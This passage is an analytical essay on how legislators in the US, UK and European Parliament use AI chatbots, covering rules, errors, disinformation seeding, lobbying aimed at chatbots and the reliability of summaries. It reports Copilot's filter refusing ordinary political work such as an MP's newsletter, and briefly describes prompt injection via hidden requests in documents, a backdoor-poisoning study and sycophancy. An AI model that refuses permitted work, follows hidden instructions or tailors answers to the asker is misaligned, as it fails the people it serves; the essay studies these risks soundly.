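Most of these are questions of fact, which a member could check, but checking takes time, which was in short supply. Noah Law, a Labour MP who uses ChatGPT "like Google", told PoliticsHome that the extra checks sometimes make the work longer. Kent Roe, a member of South Dakota's House, says he sometimes runs a prompt "ten times or a hundred times over" to find the right answer. This shows how consistent the chatbot is, which is useful to know, but a model that has learned something false can give the same wrong answer each time.

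Ro Khanna in Congress and Clyde Vanel in New York's Assembly disclosed in 2023 that they draft with AI, and Alexander Kolodin in Arizona did so in 2024, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026). One Republican congressional aide writes amendments to spending bills with Microsoft Copilot. Drafting with AI changes what a chamber votes on more than how members vote, and members were already introducing text that lobbyists had written for them. House lawyers complain that AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write from scratch, according to Stan's *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (2026).

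Legislators and their aides also use assistants in committee deliberation. The same aide's subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions for them. The choice of witnesses may matter more than the questions, because it determines whose evidence members hear. Research cited by Hagedorn shows that committees already tend to invite experts who agree with the chair. An assistant could widen the list, or it could just supply more names of the kind the chair's staff asked for. In April 2026, Senator Angus King of Maine consulted Claude in the middle of a hearing to get figures on wind and solar capacity before he questioned the energy secretary about cancelled projects. King told NOTUS that he finds it very useful for data and is careful with its analysis (Larreal, 2026, *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI*). A Vermont legislator checks lobbyists'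 claims in the same way.

Roe also uses chatbots to craft arguments and think over his talking points, and he asks Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, to put draft bills through what he calls a "constitutional stress test". Representative Sean Willcott of Kansas, speaking to a committee about AI in February 2026, said that AI had helped write his remarks. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, told the Post that she can now hear when a colleague is reading a speech written by a chatbot.

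PoliticsHome tried to measure the same thing at Westminster by counting uses of "I rise to speak", one of the phrases ChatGPT often uses that Reader's office makes a game of spotting. The phrase appeared 601 times in the official record of both Houses in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 131 in the same months of 2024 and 227 in 2023. The 2024 count is a poor baseline because a general election kept Parliament from sitting for several weeks, but the 2025 count is still about 2.6 times that of 2023. The election also brought in hundreds of new MPs, some of whom may simply like a formal opening. The way MPs write speeches has probably changed, but the count doesn't show how many speeches a chatbot wrote, or whether the MPs had already settled on a position before asking for one.

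Of the ways legislators use AI assistants, summarising bills is the closest to the vote. Kansas News Service's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse* reported in March 2026 that several lawmakers said they had used a chatbot to summarise a bill before a hearing or a vote. Such a summary serves much the same purpose as Zelizer's printed briefings, except that nobody has checked it first and nobody is in the room to answer questions about it.

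The Post, The Economist and Kansas News Service do not report that any legislator they interviewed asked a chatbot how to vote. This is mildly reassuring, but few politicians would volunteer that they had. A chatbot's answer may also influence a vote when the member didn't ask for a recommendation. For example, a member who asks whether a bill is constitutional and is told it isn't has been given a strong reason to vote against it.

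### Rules in the US Congress

Both chambers of the US Congress allow members and staff to use Copilot, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for official work, and the House also allows Claude. In 2024 the House Administration Committee held a private bipartisan meeting with House officers, outside experts and about 150 chiefs of staff. The meeting led to the first AI guidance on Capitol Hill. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in the summer of 2025 and let offices sign up from January 2026. About half are in use. According to people who know the House's operations, one motive was to keep up with the executive branch, which Congress has to oversee and which was adopting AI quickly.

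The Senate is more cautious about newer products. In September, McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices have ordinary chatbots but don't have permission to use the more advanced tools that senators are debating how to regulate. In June, the Committee on House Administration held a full committee hearing on AI and Congress's own nonpartisan researchers, *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026).

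Current House guidance, as the Post describes it, prohibits four things:

- putting sensitive material, such as information about constituents, into a chatbot
- making deepfakes
- making personnel decisions with AI
- finalising legislation with AI

A chatbot may therefore help write a bill if a person finishes it, and may draft a reply to a constituent if it isn't told who the constituent is. These are sensible rules about privacy and authorship, but none of the four covers a member asking a chatbot whether a bill is a good idea.

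Staff who break the rules can lose access to AI tools, lose their jobs, or face fines and prison. Nobody the Post interviewed could name a case in which either chamber had formally disciplined anyone. The House's chief administrative officer would not comment on enforcement and the Senate's sergeant at arms did not reply, so there may have been cases that nobody mentioned. The chambers rely largely on staff to report their colleagues or themselves, and most of those interviewed said they did not know the rules. A former senior Republican aide said AI use was "a free-for-all" in their office, which paid for both ChatGPT and Claude.

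The best-known incident broke no rule. In the summer of 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed one of several hundred amendments to the annual defence bill. The accompanying summary opened with a garbled line containing a time stamp and the words "Claude responded", because an aide had pasted a chatbot's answer into the public record. "Most staff use it," Luna wrote when a screenshot circulated. She told the Post that she prefers Grok herself, and that it was not illegal for an aide to produce a summary this way.

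She was right about the rules. But other offices have hundreds of amendments to get through and are likely to read only the summary, so a mistake in it could mislead people who had no idea that a chatbot was involved. The incident also shows how little outsiders can see, since nobody would have known about the chatbot if the aide had deleted one line.

Individual offices can set stricter rules, and in theory the House requires a written policy from any office that wants Copilot. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan lets her staff use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work, but not to generate final products such as floor speeches. She said she did not want shoddy work in her memos. Her staff must take training, may not upload personal information about her or her constituents, and are subject to unannounced spot checks.

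Memos are the right concern because, in an office with staff, a chatbot's answer would usually influence a member's vote through them. Someone spot-checking a memo will catch an invented bill number or a clumsy paragraph, but is much less likely to notice that a well-written memo leaves out the best argument for the other side. An aide who rewords the chatbot's answer also complies fully with the policy.

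### The assistant that won't do politics

Copilot's own filters, not the House's rules, also stop it from criticising parties, politicians or political groups. One staff member showed the Post a reply in which Copilot ruled out writing even tweets attacking Democrats or Republicans.

The UK Parliament has had the same problem with Microsoft's Copilot. Sarah Davies, the Clerk Assistant and a senior official of the House of Commons, calls it a "political content blocker" in *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* (2026), a paper she wrote for an international meeting of parliamentary secretaries-general. She explains that Copilot's filters block or deflect requests that could plausibly be political advocacy or an attempt to influence an election, to reduce the risk of misinformation or unintended persuasion. The filters stopped an MP from writing a newsletter.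 Parliament's digital staff have raised the problem with Microsoft, and Davies thinks it may limit how many people use the tool.

This safeguard is reasonable for most workplaces, but in a legislature it excludes a large part of the job, because much of a member's work is opposing the other side's proposals. When Copilot refuses a request, staff can use ChatGPT or Claude, which the House also permits, or a personal account. The refusals may help explain why half of the House's licences are idle, though that is a guess.

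An assistant that refuses to attack a party is not necessarily neutral. Copilot can still summarise a tax bill in a way that stresses the cost or the benefit. Users will find a tilt in emphasis much harder to notice than a refusal, and neither Davies nor the Post reports that anyone has tested for one in either legislature.

### Small staffs and fast sessions

State legislators say they use AI assistants because they have nobody else to ask. "You have a lot of workload and no staff to help you out," Hoheisel said of Kansas. South Dakota has the smallest legislative staff in the country. About 60 people help the whole legislature with research and drafting, and members have no full-time staff of their own. Roe appraises farmland for a living, sits on a utility company's board and his church's council, and legislates for up to 40 days a year. Hulse uses AI for almost everything, including policy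 research, constituents' email, speeches and bills.

The pace of a session adds to this. In February 2026 the Kansas House voted on 113 bills in two days. Even if it had sat around the clock, it would have had only about 25 minutes for each bill, including the vote. Representative Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, a Democrat who distrusts chatbots and reads testimony herself, blamed the leadership for rushing. She said many colleagues were turning to chatbots "because they have no other choice." She also pointed out that the legislature already employs people to write summaries and find figures.

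Congress has thousands of staff who also use AI heavily, so a lack of staff alone doesn't explain its use. Staff numbers may have more effect on who reads the AI's answer. In Congress the reader is usually an aide, who may know the subject and will be held responsible if the memo is wrong. In the South Dakota or Kansas legislature, the answer often goes straight to the member who votes. No survey has compared use across legislatures of different sizes, so the evidence linking small staffs to heavy use is what legislators say about themselves. Their account is plausible and fits Zelizer's experiment, in which briefings had an effect in a legislature where hardly anyone else was supplying information on the subject.

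Chatbots benefit part-time legislators by making them less dependent on lobbyists, who have always been ready to supply summaries. Hoheisel likes the tools but worries that they take away independent thought. "Your constituents aren't electing Claude or ChatGPT," he told The Economist. Chatbots have also given him false information, particularly about court decisions.

Few states have rules for how legislatures use AI. McNally reports that the share of legislative offices with a formal AI policy rose from 20% to 23.5% in the year when use by staff more than doubled. Kansas has no guidelines for its legislators. Altaf Uddin, the legislature's chief information technology officer, doesn't want AI drafting bills or amendments for now, because adding or dropping a "not" can reverse what a bill means. His view determines which systems the legislature installs, but it doesn't stop members from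 using AI on their phones.

Existing policies are mostly for staff. Idaho's Legislative Services Office issued guidance to its employees in April 2026 and trained them in person. One document explains that a chatbot produces text by prediction and does not look up facts, and concludes that it is suitable for drafting, summarising and formatting but not for authoritative statements. The other works through a real task, summarising a treatment centre's funding for the legislature's budget committee. After several prompts, it tells staff, "This is where we leave ChatGPT and do the remaining work by hand," and they must then check every figure and statement. A legislator who reads that summary gets much the same protection as from any other staff paper, but one who asks ChatGPT directly does not have that protection.

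Other legislatures have concentrated on supplying the tools. Massachusetts gave its legislative staff Copilot in the summer of 2025. In Iowa's House, Republican and Democratic staff both used Legible, a commercial platform made for legislatures, to analyse and track more than 2,000 bills in the 2025 session. Staff can also use it to ask questions about a bill's text. Washington State is rewriting the AI policy that covers its whole legislature. California Assembly member Maggy Krell planned to propose a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 to prevent AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking, though she would still allow it for research and summaries.

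### The European Parliament

About 2,100 people in the European Parliament, roughly a fifth of the staff, use AI every day, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI*, which follows Politico's reporting in July 2026. That month, several committee chairs complained that members (MEPs) and their assistants were relying on AI to write amendments. The chairs had noticed a surge in amendments that needed translating, some recognisable styles, and occasional references to laws that do not exist.

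The Parliament's main answer is its own platform, the EPGenAI Hub, meant to stop people from pasting parliamentary documents into public chatbots the Parliament does not control. Users choose a model according to how sensitive the task is. Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Mistral Small run inside the Parliament's systems, while the more powerful ChatGPT and Claude run outside and are for less sensitive work. The rollout could have begun in September, but in November the Parliament was still building the platform.

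The design addresses confidentiality, but members have to put their most sensitive questions, such as those about an unpublished compromise text, to the weaker models. The Hub would also do little about the chairs' complaint, since members can produce large numbers of amendments with an official chatbot too. The parliament wants Europe to depend less on American technology, yet most of the models it offers members are American. Its press service says the selection is under review.

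Since April 2024, European Parliament staff have had to label work they did with AI, and they may not put sensitive information into public tools. MEPs do not have to disclose AI use in amendments, written questions or speeches. The administration can give orders to its employees, but binding elected members would probably require a change to the Parliament's rules of procedure, which has to go through the constitutional affairs committee. Idaho's guidance has the same gap between staff and members.

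The Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, said at an event on 4 November 2026 that drafting an amendment with AI cannot replace "constructive debate with a colleague" (Griera 2026, *Metsola tells MEPs not to rely on AI when drafting laws*). Her remark fits the evidence from the caucus Zelizer studied, where discussion won support from members of the other party who were in the room. A member who drafts an amendment alone with a chatbot may write a good one but have no support for it from colleagues.

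At the same event, the secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, gave an example of the harm. An AI tool had misinformed an MEP about the law, and the Parliament's lawyers took two days to show the mistake (Stanciuc, 2026, *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*). The tool's influence on the MEP's beliefs came to light because the lawyers got involved. If the MEP had kept the advice private and voted on it, there would have been no record of that influence.

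Chiocchetti promised new guidelines with three principles: being open about using AI, keeping sensitive files out of public tools, and checking all work before it goes out. A week later, MEPs voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution stating that AI may support EU lawmaking but should not replace human political responsibility (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, 2026). Few members would openly dispute that principle, but it gives MEPs no guidance on how much to rely on an AI summary.

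### The UK Parliament

Westminster's official projects are more modest. The most successful ones Davies describes help staff find things. Clerks who process MPs' written questions were sometimes receiving 500 or more a day, up from about 300 in the past. A pilot produced a search tool that recognises questions with the same meaning in different words, which makes duplicates much easier to spot. The pilot's intended editing tool made less progress, and the office eventually reduced the number of rules that questions had to satisfy.

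House of Lords staff are testing AI for work closer to deliberation, summarising the written evidence sent to select committees, which investigate a subject and report on it. Committees often receive more evidence than their members can read, so the summaries may determine which witnesses' arguments members see. The work has not gone beyond a proof of concept and further testing.

The full version of Copilot can search a user's documents and email. Late in the trial, staff found that old document-sharing links might let it show people material they should not see, including papers protected by parliamentary privilege. Parliament paused the full rollout while it checked the permissions, but it still aims to have 1,000 active Copilot users by April 2027. An assistant built to sort one MP's inbox and draft standard replies never went live because it was too expensive and complicated.

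Davies writes that AI projects can reach approval by four routes at once: as AI projects, as part of a savings programme, through the digital service's ordinary planning, or because staff have built something themselves. Several boards oversee them, and MPs contribute through the Speaker's steering group on AI and various committees. Davies calls bringing all this together "a considerable leap of synthesis". She also notes that the people involved in a project often give different accounts of it afterwards. Even for the successful search tool, estimates of the time saved vary.

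She recommends a list of questions for digital staff, users and a manager to agree on before they start. It covers what the problem is, whether it needs AI or just a change of process, how the project could end, and what the fallback is. Most organisations would benefit from this list, but it is a plan for managing projects, and the Copilot trial will similarly concentrate on value for money and team productivity. A tool that made offices faster could therefore pass both tests even if it left MPs slightly worse informed.

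### Missing records

No legislature has published what its members ask chatbots. The conversations are stored, at least for a while, in the accounts of members and staff and on the suppliers' computers, but researchers can't see them. Washington State has not settled whether its legislative staff's prompts are public records. Dille (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* that two senior House Democrats are pressing for records of the president's chatbot use, which the law on presidential records may require him to keep. The federal freedom of information law does not apply to Congress itself. There is a fair argument for keeping members' questions private, because a log of them would show opponents and lobbyists where a member was undecided.

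No one has measured reliance either. Licence counts and daily use show only how many people have a tool and how often they open it. A member who asks one question about the bill on the floor and believes the answer relies on the assistant more than one who asks forty trivial questions a day. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know what the member thought beforehand, whether they checked the reply, and what they did next. Penta's question about whether AI informs people's perspective comes closest, but it covers none of these three things.

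The effect on votes would be difficult to establish even with good logs. House offices chose whether to take up Copilot, so those that use it probably already differed from the rest in their staff, their workload and perhaps their politics. A difference in how the two groups vote now would therefore prove little, just as friends voting alike does not prove that they influenced each other. If the House had instead assigned the first few thousand licences by lottery, researchers could have made a fair comparison of cosponsorships and votes, much like the one Zelizer's random briefings allowed.

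## What an assistant's answer is made of, and how bad material gets in

A complete log of a member's chatbot conversations would still omit most of what shaped the answers. An assistant draws on text it was trained on months or years earlier, instructions from its supplier, documents the user attaches and pages it finds on the web. Source contamination means false, planted or one-sided material reaching an answer through any of these. Members have always relied on one-sided sources, but they could usually tell whose side a source was on.

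### One question, step by step

Suppose a member asks what a housing bill would cost. The earliest source of the answer is the model's training data. Anything the model learned from it about rent subsidies or earlier housing bills is stored across billions of numerical settings. The data doesn't include a bill introduced last week. The member can't see what the data contains, and even the supplier can't reliably trace a sentence in an answer to particular documents.

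An answer also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that the supplier or operator writes and the user usually doesn't see. These may set the tone, rule out some subjects or favour certain sources. A member notices when an assistant refuses a request, as Copilot does with attacks on politicians, but would find it much harder to notice that the assistant had been told to prefer one set of budget figures over another.

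The member may also attach documents, such as the bill, a committee report or a briefing from a builders' association. Members control this stage better than any other, though few will have read every page they attach.

Then the assistant may search the web or a document store, a step called retrieval. It turns the question into one or more queries, gets back a list of pages and copies passages from some of them into the text the model will work from. The member often sees links to a few pages, but usually not the pages the assistant passed over or the reasons it ranked one above another. The links can also be incomplete. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids* (2026), an audit by the Global Disinformation Index, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 searched in two ways and gave citations for only one of them, so the auditors had to work out its sources from the wording of the answers.

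Finally, the model writes the answer a word or part of a word at a time:

p(y₁, …, yₙ | s, d, r, q) = ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | s, d, r, q, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here s is the system prompt, d the attached documents, r the retrieved passages, q the question and y₁ to yₙ the words of the answer. The function p is what the model learned in training, and the product means that each word depends on everything before it. The process doesn't label words with their sources. If the answer says the bill would cost $2 billion a year, the figure could come from an official estimate in r, the builders' briefing in d or a different bill in the training data. It could also have no source, because sentences like that usually contain a figure and the model may simply supply one. The answer looks the same on the screen in each case. A link helps only if the member opens it and finds the figure there.

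### Invented facts and citations

An assistant's inventions are easiest to spot when people ask it about things that don't exist. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing Semafor, reports that when people asked Politico's AI policy-report tool about lobbying by the Basket Weavers Guild, it produced a detailed account of the guild's campaign for data privacy before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The guild is made up, but the committee is real, which makes the account easy to believe. The tool also described lobbying on a tax bill by the League of Left-Handed Plumbers, which doesn't exist either.

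Assistants also get factual questions wrong. Forum AI, which evaluates AI systems, put 3,136 questions about the news to four leading chatbots and had experts judge 12,542 answers (*Introducing NewsBench*). Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI's headline is that 90% were flawed, but that figure also counts partisan lean and poor choice of sources, on which judges can reasonably differ.

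Citations can also fail in less dramatic ways. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites research from Washington University in St. Louis on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. About one in nine factual claims had no support in the pages cited. Only a small fraction of those claims were fabricated; usually the source was missing. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* also lists misattributed quotations, broken links, and citations of copied articles instead of the originals. A member who follows a link to a copy may never learn who first published the information.

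### Fifteen Romanian bills

The nearest thing to a test of assistants on a legislator's own material comes from Romania. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models descriptions of 15 law proposals and asked them to write the most likely official memorandum explaining why each law was needed. Each model tried each proposal five times, producing 450 outputs. An AI judge compared these with the real memoranda and scored them from 1 to 5.

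GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 4.6 for overall closeness, and three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.0. Companies have released much stronger models since. Scores were highest, averaging 4.53, for proposals that made procedural changes or put European Union directives into national law. They were lowest, averaging 3.93, for politically unusual proposals, such as a plan to earmark money for a particular religious institution. For these, the models wrote plausible reasons from general templates without knowing the politics involved.

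This pattern is plausible, since an EU directive comes with published reasons that governments across the Union repeat. The scores are weaker evidence. The judge never gave less than 3 and tended to score longer answers higher (a correlation of 0.56), and the stronger models wrote roughly twice as much as the others, or more. The 450 outputs also cover only 15 bills.

Answers also depend on the instructions. Lucau and Voicu asked for the *most likely* reasons, so a model that made some up was following the instructions. An assistant with a search tool, asked why a sponsor had proposed the bill, might search for the answer or report that it had none. Matching the official memorandum also doesn't make an answer right, because the memorandum presents the case for the bill. An answer that pointed out a flaw in the memorandum's cost estimate could score lower for doing so.

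Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.45 for covering the right arguments but 4.09 for facts. Its outputs were well organised but contained invented article numbers and wrong dates. Lucau and Voicu call this a "competence trap", because a well-organised memo discourages checking. They did not test that effect on readers, but it is plausible.

### AI drafts in the House lawyers' office

The same kind of error is reaching the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into bills. In August 2026 Politico interviewed eight people who work or have worked with the office. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* reports their complaints alongside the office's testimony. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, said that AI has trouble working out whether a subsidy should be a grant or a tax credit, deduction or exclusion. Another person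 gave the example of a draft that defines "state" as the 50 states, which can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a programme. Drafts also cite the wrong statutes.

These mistakes change who gets the money, and a reader who isn't a lawyer would probably miss them. Many of the drafts come from outside Congress. Gizmodo reports that one of Politico's anonymous staffers blamed people and organisations that get legislative text from Claude or ChatGPT.

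The scale of the problem is uncertain. Politico cited a 72% rise in requests to the office, but that compares only the first 60 days of this Congress with the same days of the last one. Over 13 months the rise was 5.7%, and neither figure shows how many requests involved AI drafts. Warren Burke, who heads the office, was predicting an increase when he wrote in March that it was "bracing for AI to expand our workload". Politico also reported that no bill put to a vote in either chamber has turned out to be entirely AI-written.

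The office still filters a great deal of text. It prepared 30,494 bills in the last Congress, nearly three times as many as members introduced. It had 78 attorneys in the first year of this Congress, and 58% of its attorneys have less than ten years' service. When a member asks a chatbot to explain a bill, the answer doesn't go through that filter. One of the office's tools shows how a bill would change existing law and returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence. General-purpose chatbots are much more likely to answer anyway.

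### Planted falsehoods and missing facts

Assistants can make up falsehoods without outside help, but some people also publish falsehoods for them to find. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of Moscow-based websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites the American Sunlight Project's estimate that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to NewsGuard, these are aimed mainly at chatbots. NewsGuard tracks online falsehoods and sells reliability ratings for news sites, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The Daily Declaration's *Sobering Study Uncovers Russian Propaganda in AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that seven of ten chatbots in NewsGuard's audit cited the network's articles.

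beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) quotes a broader NewsGuard audit from that August. In 2026 NPR worked with NewsGuard on a test that also included search engines, and GDI looked at claims that mainstream news had hardly covered. The results differ widely.

| Audit | Date | Chatbots and questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard on the Pravda network | March 2025 | Ten chatbots, false claims from the network | Repeated the claims 33% of the time |
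| NewsGuard on controversial news | August 2025 | Ten chatbots, false claims in the news | Repeated them 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier |
| NPR and NewsGuard | July 2026 | Six chatbots, 30 questions on 15 false claims spread by Russia, China or Iran | Debunked about three-quarters |
| GDI | October 2026 (published) | Two models, 128 answers each on contested or false claims with little mainstream coverage | Repeated 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) |

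These figures don't form a trend, because the auditors asked different things. NewsGuard includes leading questions and prompts like those a propagandist might write. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends this as testing models where the stakes are highest. That is reasonable for a stress test, but the result is not the error rate an ordinary user would see.

The rise from 18% to 35% also needs adjusting, because the chatbots declined 31% of the questions in August 2024 and none a year later. If the 18% is a share of all questions, about 26% of the answers they gave in 2024 contained false information. Accuracy still got worse, but by less than the unadjusted figures show.

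The NPR test is the most relevant to a member choosing between a chatbot and a search engine. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, and the AI summaries above search results failed more often. The reporters checked the gist of each answer, not every sentence. Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France repeated a false story and mentioned doubts about it only in the sixth paragraph, which a member on the way to a vote might not reach.

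GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim but attached a warning, so the problem is smaller than the figure suggests. The auditors asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral said yes, although its answers fell into four quite different types when the auditors asked eight times. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of its answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48%. That comes to about a fifth of all Claude's answers and a third of Mistral's.

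There is some dispute over why chatbots repeat such claims. NewsGuard stresses deliberate seeding, in which propagandists flood search results and the programs that collect web pages. The other explanation is what GDI calls a data void, where no reliable source has written about the subject and the assistant uses whatever there is. Blocking the planted sites helps if seeding is the cause, but filling a data void requires someone to publish accurate information.

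Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more errors where questionable sources abound and reliable ones are sparse, which fits both explanations. GDI's test on Claude separates them a little better. Sites from a list of 191 known propaganda sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, but for only one when the list was blocked. Yet about as many answers agreed with the false claim either way (10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is too small to be conclusive, and other sites may have copied the same stories, but the result suggests that removing planted pages does little good if there is nothing better to find. Seeding and voids are probably parts of one process, in which propagandists succeed most on subjects that others have neglected.

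No audit has tested assistants on ordinary legislation, where voids must be common. A national budget gets thousands of articles, but a state bill on housing permits may get only the sponsor's press release, a page from the interest group that cares most, and one article in a local paper, if the area still has one. An assistant could report all of these sources accurately and still give a badly one-sided account.

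### Pages written for chatbots to cite

Interest groups have noticed this opportunity. Marketing firms sell "generative engine optimization" (GEO), which The Star's *Chatbots are the new influencers brands must woo* (2026) compares to getting a company onto Google's first page. Everything-PR's *GEO for Public Affairs* promotes it for lobbying, telling clients that congressional staff now do their first research through AI, including for hearings and briefing memos, and that "whoever owns the citation shapes the policy frame." McGuireWoods Consulting's *It's 2025. Do you know where AI is getting information* (2025) gives similar advice for advocacy campaigns.

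These firms have something to sell, so their claims are better evidence of what they intend than of what they achieve. Six months before the 2026 midterms, NOTUS found that most political operatives had no idea how to influence chatbots. The president of one liberal group said, "Nobody has written that playbook yet."

The best-documented campaign is Israel's, which lobbied Americans openly. Israel hired Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale. The contract called for websites that would produce "framing results on GPT conversations", according to Justice Department filings cited in the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*. Parscale confirmed the aim and said he was correcting Iranian falsehoods. The firm set up at least 11 sites, including Fact Signal and Paxpoint. Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* puts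 the contract at $46.5 million and reports that most of the sites get only a few hundred visitors a month.

Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that the campaign's team tested pages on a mock AI platform. The pages that did best had solid sources, a factual tone and a clear structure. A good briefing has the same qualities, so such pages are hard to filter out.

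Reporters disagree on whether the campaign works. When Drop Site asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, the answer was "Yes", and the top source was one of Parscale's sites. Copilot cited his sites too. But Axios found none of them in its ChatGPT search, and the Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any.

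Another Israeli-funded project, the Hanover Institute, published more than 100 unsigned articles in under a month, with headlines such as "How Much Palestinian Land Has Israel Taken?" 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* ran three of them through an AI detector, which classed the text of all three as entirely machine-written. The filings don't state outright that the project aims to influence language models, as Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* points out, though the format suggests it. According to Calcalist's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* (2026), Politico found ChatGPT and Perplexity citing the institute. Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* asked similar questions and found no such citations. With only a handful of questions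 asked, these tests can show that chatbots sometimes cite the institute, but not how often.

Drop Site also cites an Anthropic study in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a model, whatever its size. This is alarming but not very relevant here, because the researchers made models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, which is much simpler than changing a model's account of a war. Bad material about current politics is more likely to get in through retrieval.

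We have better evidence of how often chatbots cite partisan sites in American elections. NewsGuard checked 168 answers from seven chatbots in September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like local news. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that NPR found something similar in October. When asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 of the Beacon's stories were about McCann. The Beacon's network appeared in 19 of ChatGPT's answers, about half of those in the test. NPR could not find out who ran it.

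Parscale's sites, by contrast, carry a legally required notice that they are published on behalf of Israel. Drop Site tested whether chatbots passed this on when asked about the latest news from Paxpoint. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini did, while Perplexity and Copilot did not. The US House supplies Copilot to its offices, though that version may behave differently from the one tested.

### Hidden instructions and recycled text

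A document can also contain instructions for the assistant that reads it. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and can't always tell them apart. If someone hides a request for a favourable summary in a briefing, the assistant may follow it. Security specialists call this prompt injection. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found hidden requests for praise, aimed at AI reviewers, in 17 academic papers. No case in a legislature is publicly known, but legislatures constantly receive documents from people who want something from them. House of Lords staff are testing AI summaries of committee evidence, so they have good reason to look out for prompt injection.

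AI-written text can also enter a record without any intent to deceive, and assistants can later use it as a source. The defence bill summary that Representative Luna's office pasted from Claude was recognisably AI-written, but a tidier one would look like any other official document to an assistant that retrieved it. Citizen Portal's *CRS seeks $3.5 million to modernize tools* (2026) is an AI-written account of a House hearing at which Congress's researchers asked for money to produce more bill summaries with AI. The account carries a warning about AI mistakes, but an assistant could easily repeat its figures without the warning. Nobody has measured how often errors enter a record and reappear in assistants' answers this way.

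Machine-written text was reaching legislators before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University emailed more than 7,100 state legislators letters on issues such as gun control and schools. Students wrote some of the letters, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023) reports that legislators answered GPT-3's letters almost as often as the students', with a gap of less than two percentage points. A reply doesn't show that anyone found the letter persuasive, since many offices answer everything. But some offices now use AI to sort their mail, so an AI model may be summarising letters written by another model as the district's opinion.

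### Losing sight of the interest

Human sources are biased too, and some hide it. Lucau and Voicu point out, though, that politicians can judge a human adviser by their record and affiliations but have no comparable way to inspect a model's training.

If the builders' association's lobbyist hands a member a cost estimate, the member knows to discount it. But if the association puts the estimate on its website, an assistant retrieves it, and an aide copies the answer into a memo, the memo may read simply "the bill would cost $2 billion a year". Aides could always lose an attribution, but an assistant can drop the association's name before anyone in the office has seen it, so nobody there knows to ask who produced the estimate.

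An assistant can also help members see which interest is behind a claim. When NPR and NewsGuard asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT's answer included a warning that the signature figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. Few busy members would have checked that themselves. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes how Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, used AI tools to compare states' protections for the data they hold. After finding a California law this way, she asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, whether it had been involved. She knew whose advice she had taken when she introduced a bill based on California's.

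## When the answer depends on who is asking

Two members can get different answers from the same assistant and the same sources because their questions reveal what each already thinks. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to fit its answer to what the asker appears to believe or want. Flattery is the familiar form, but the serious problem in a legislature is that the assistant may judge the same evidence differently depending on the asker's party. This can happen even when nobody is trying to persuade the member.

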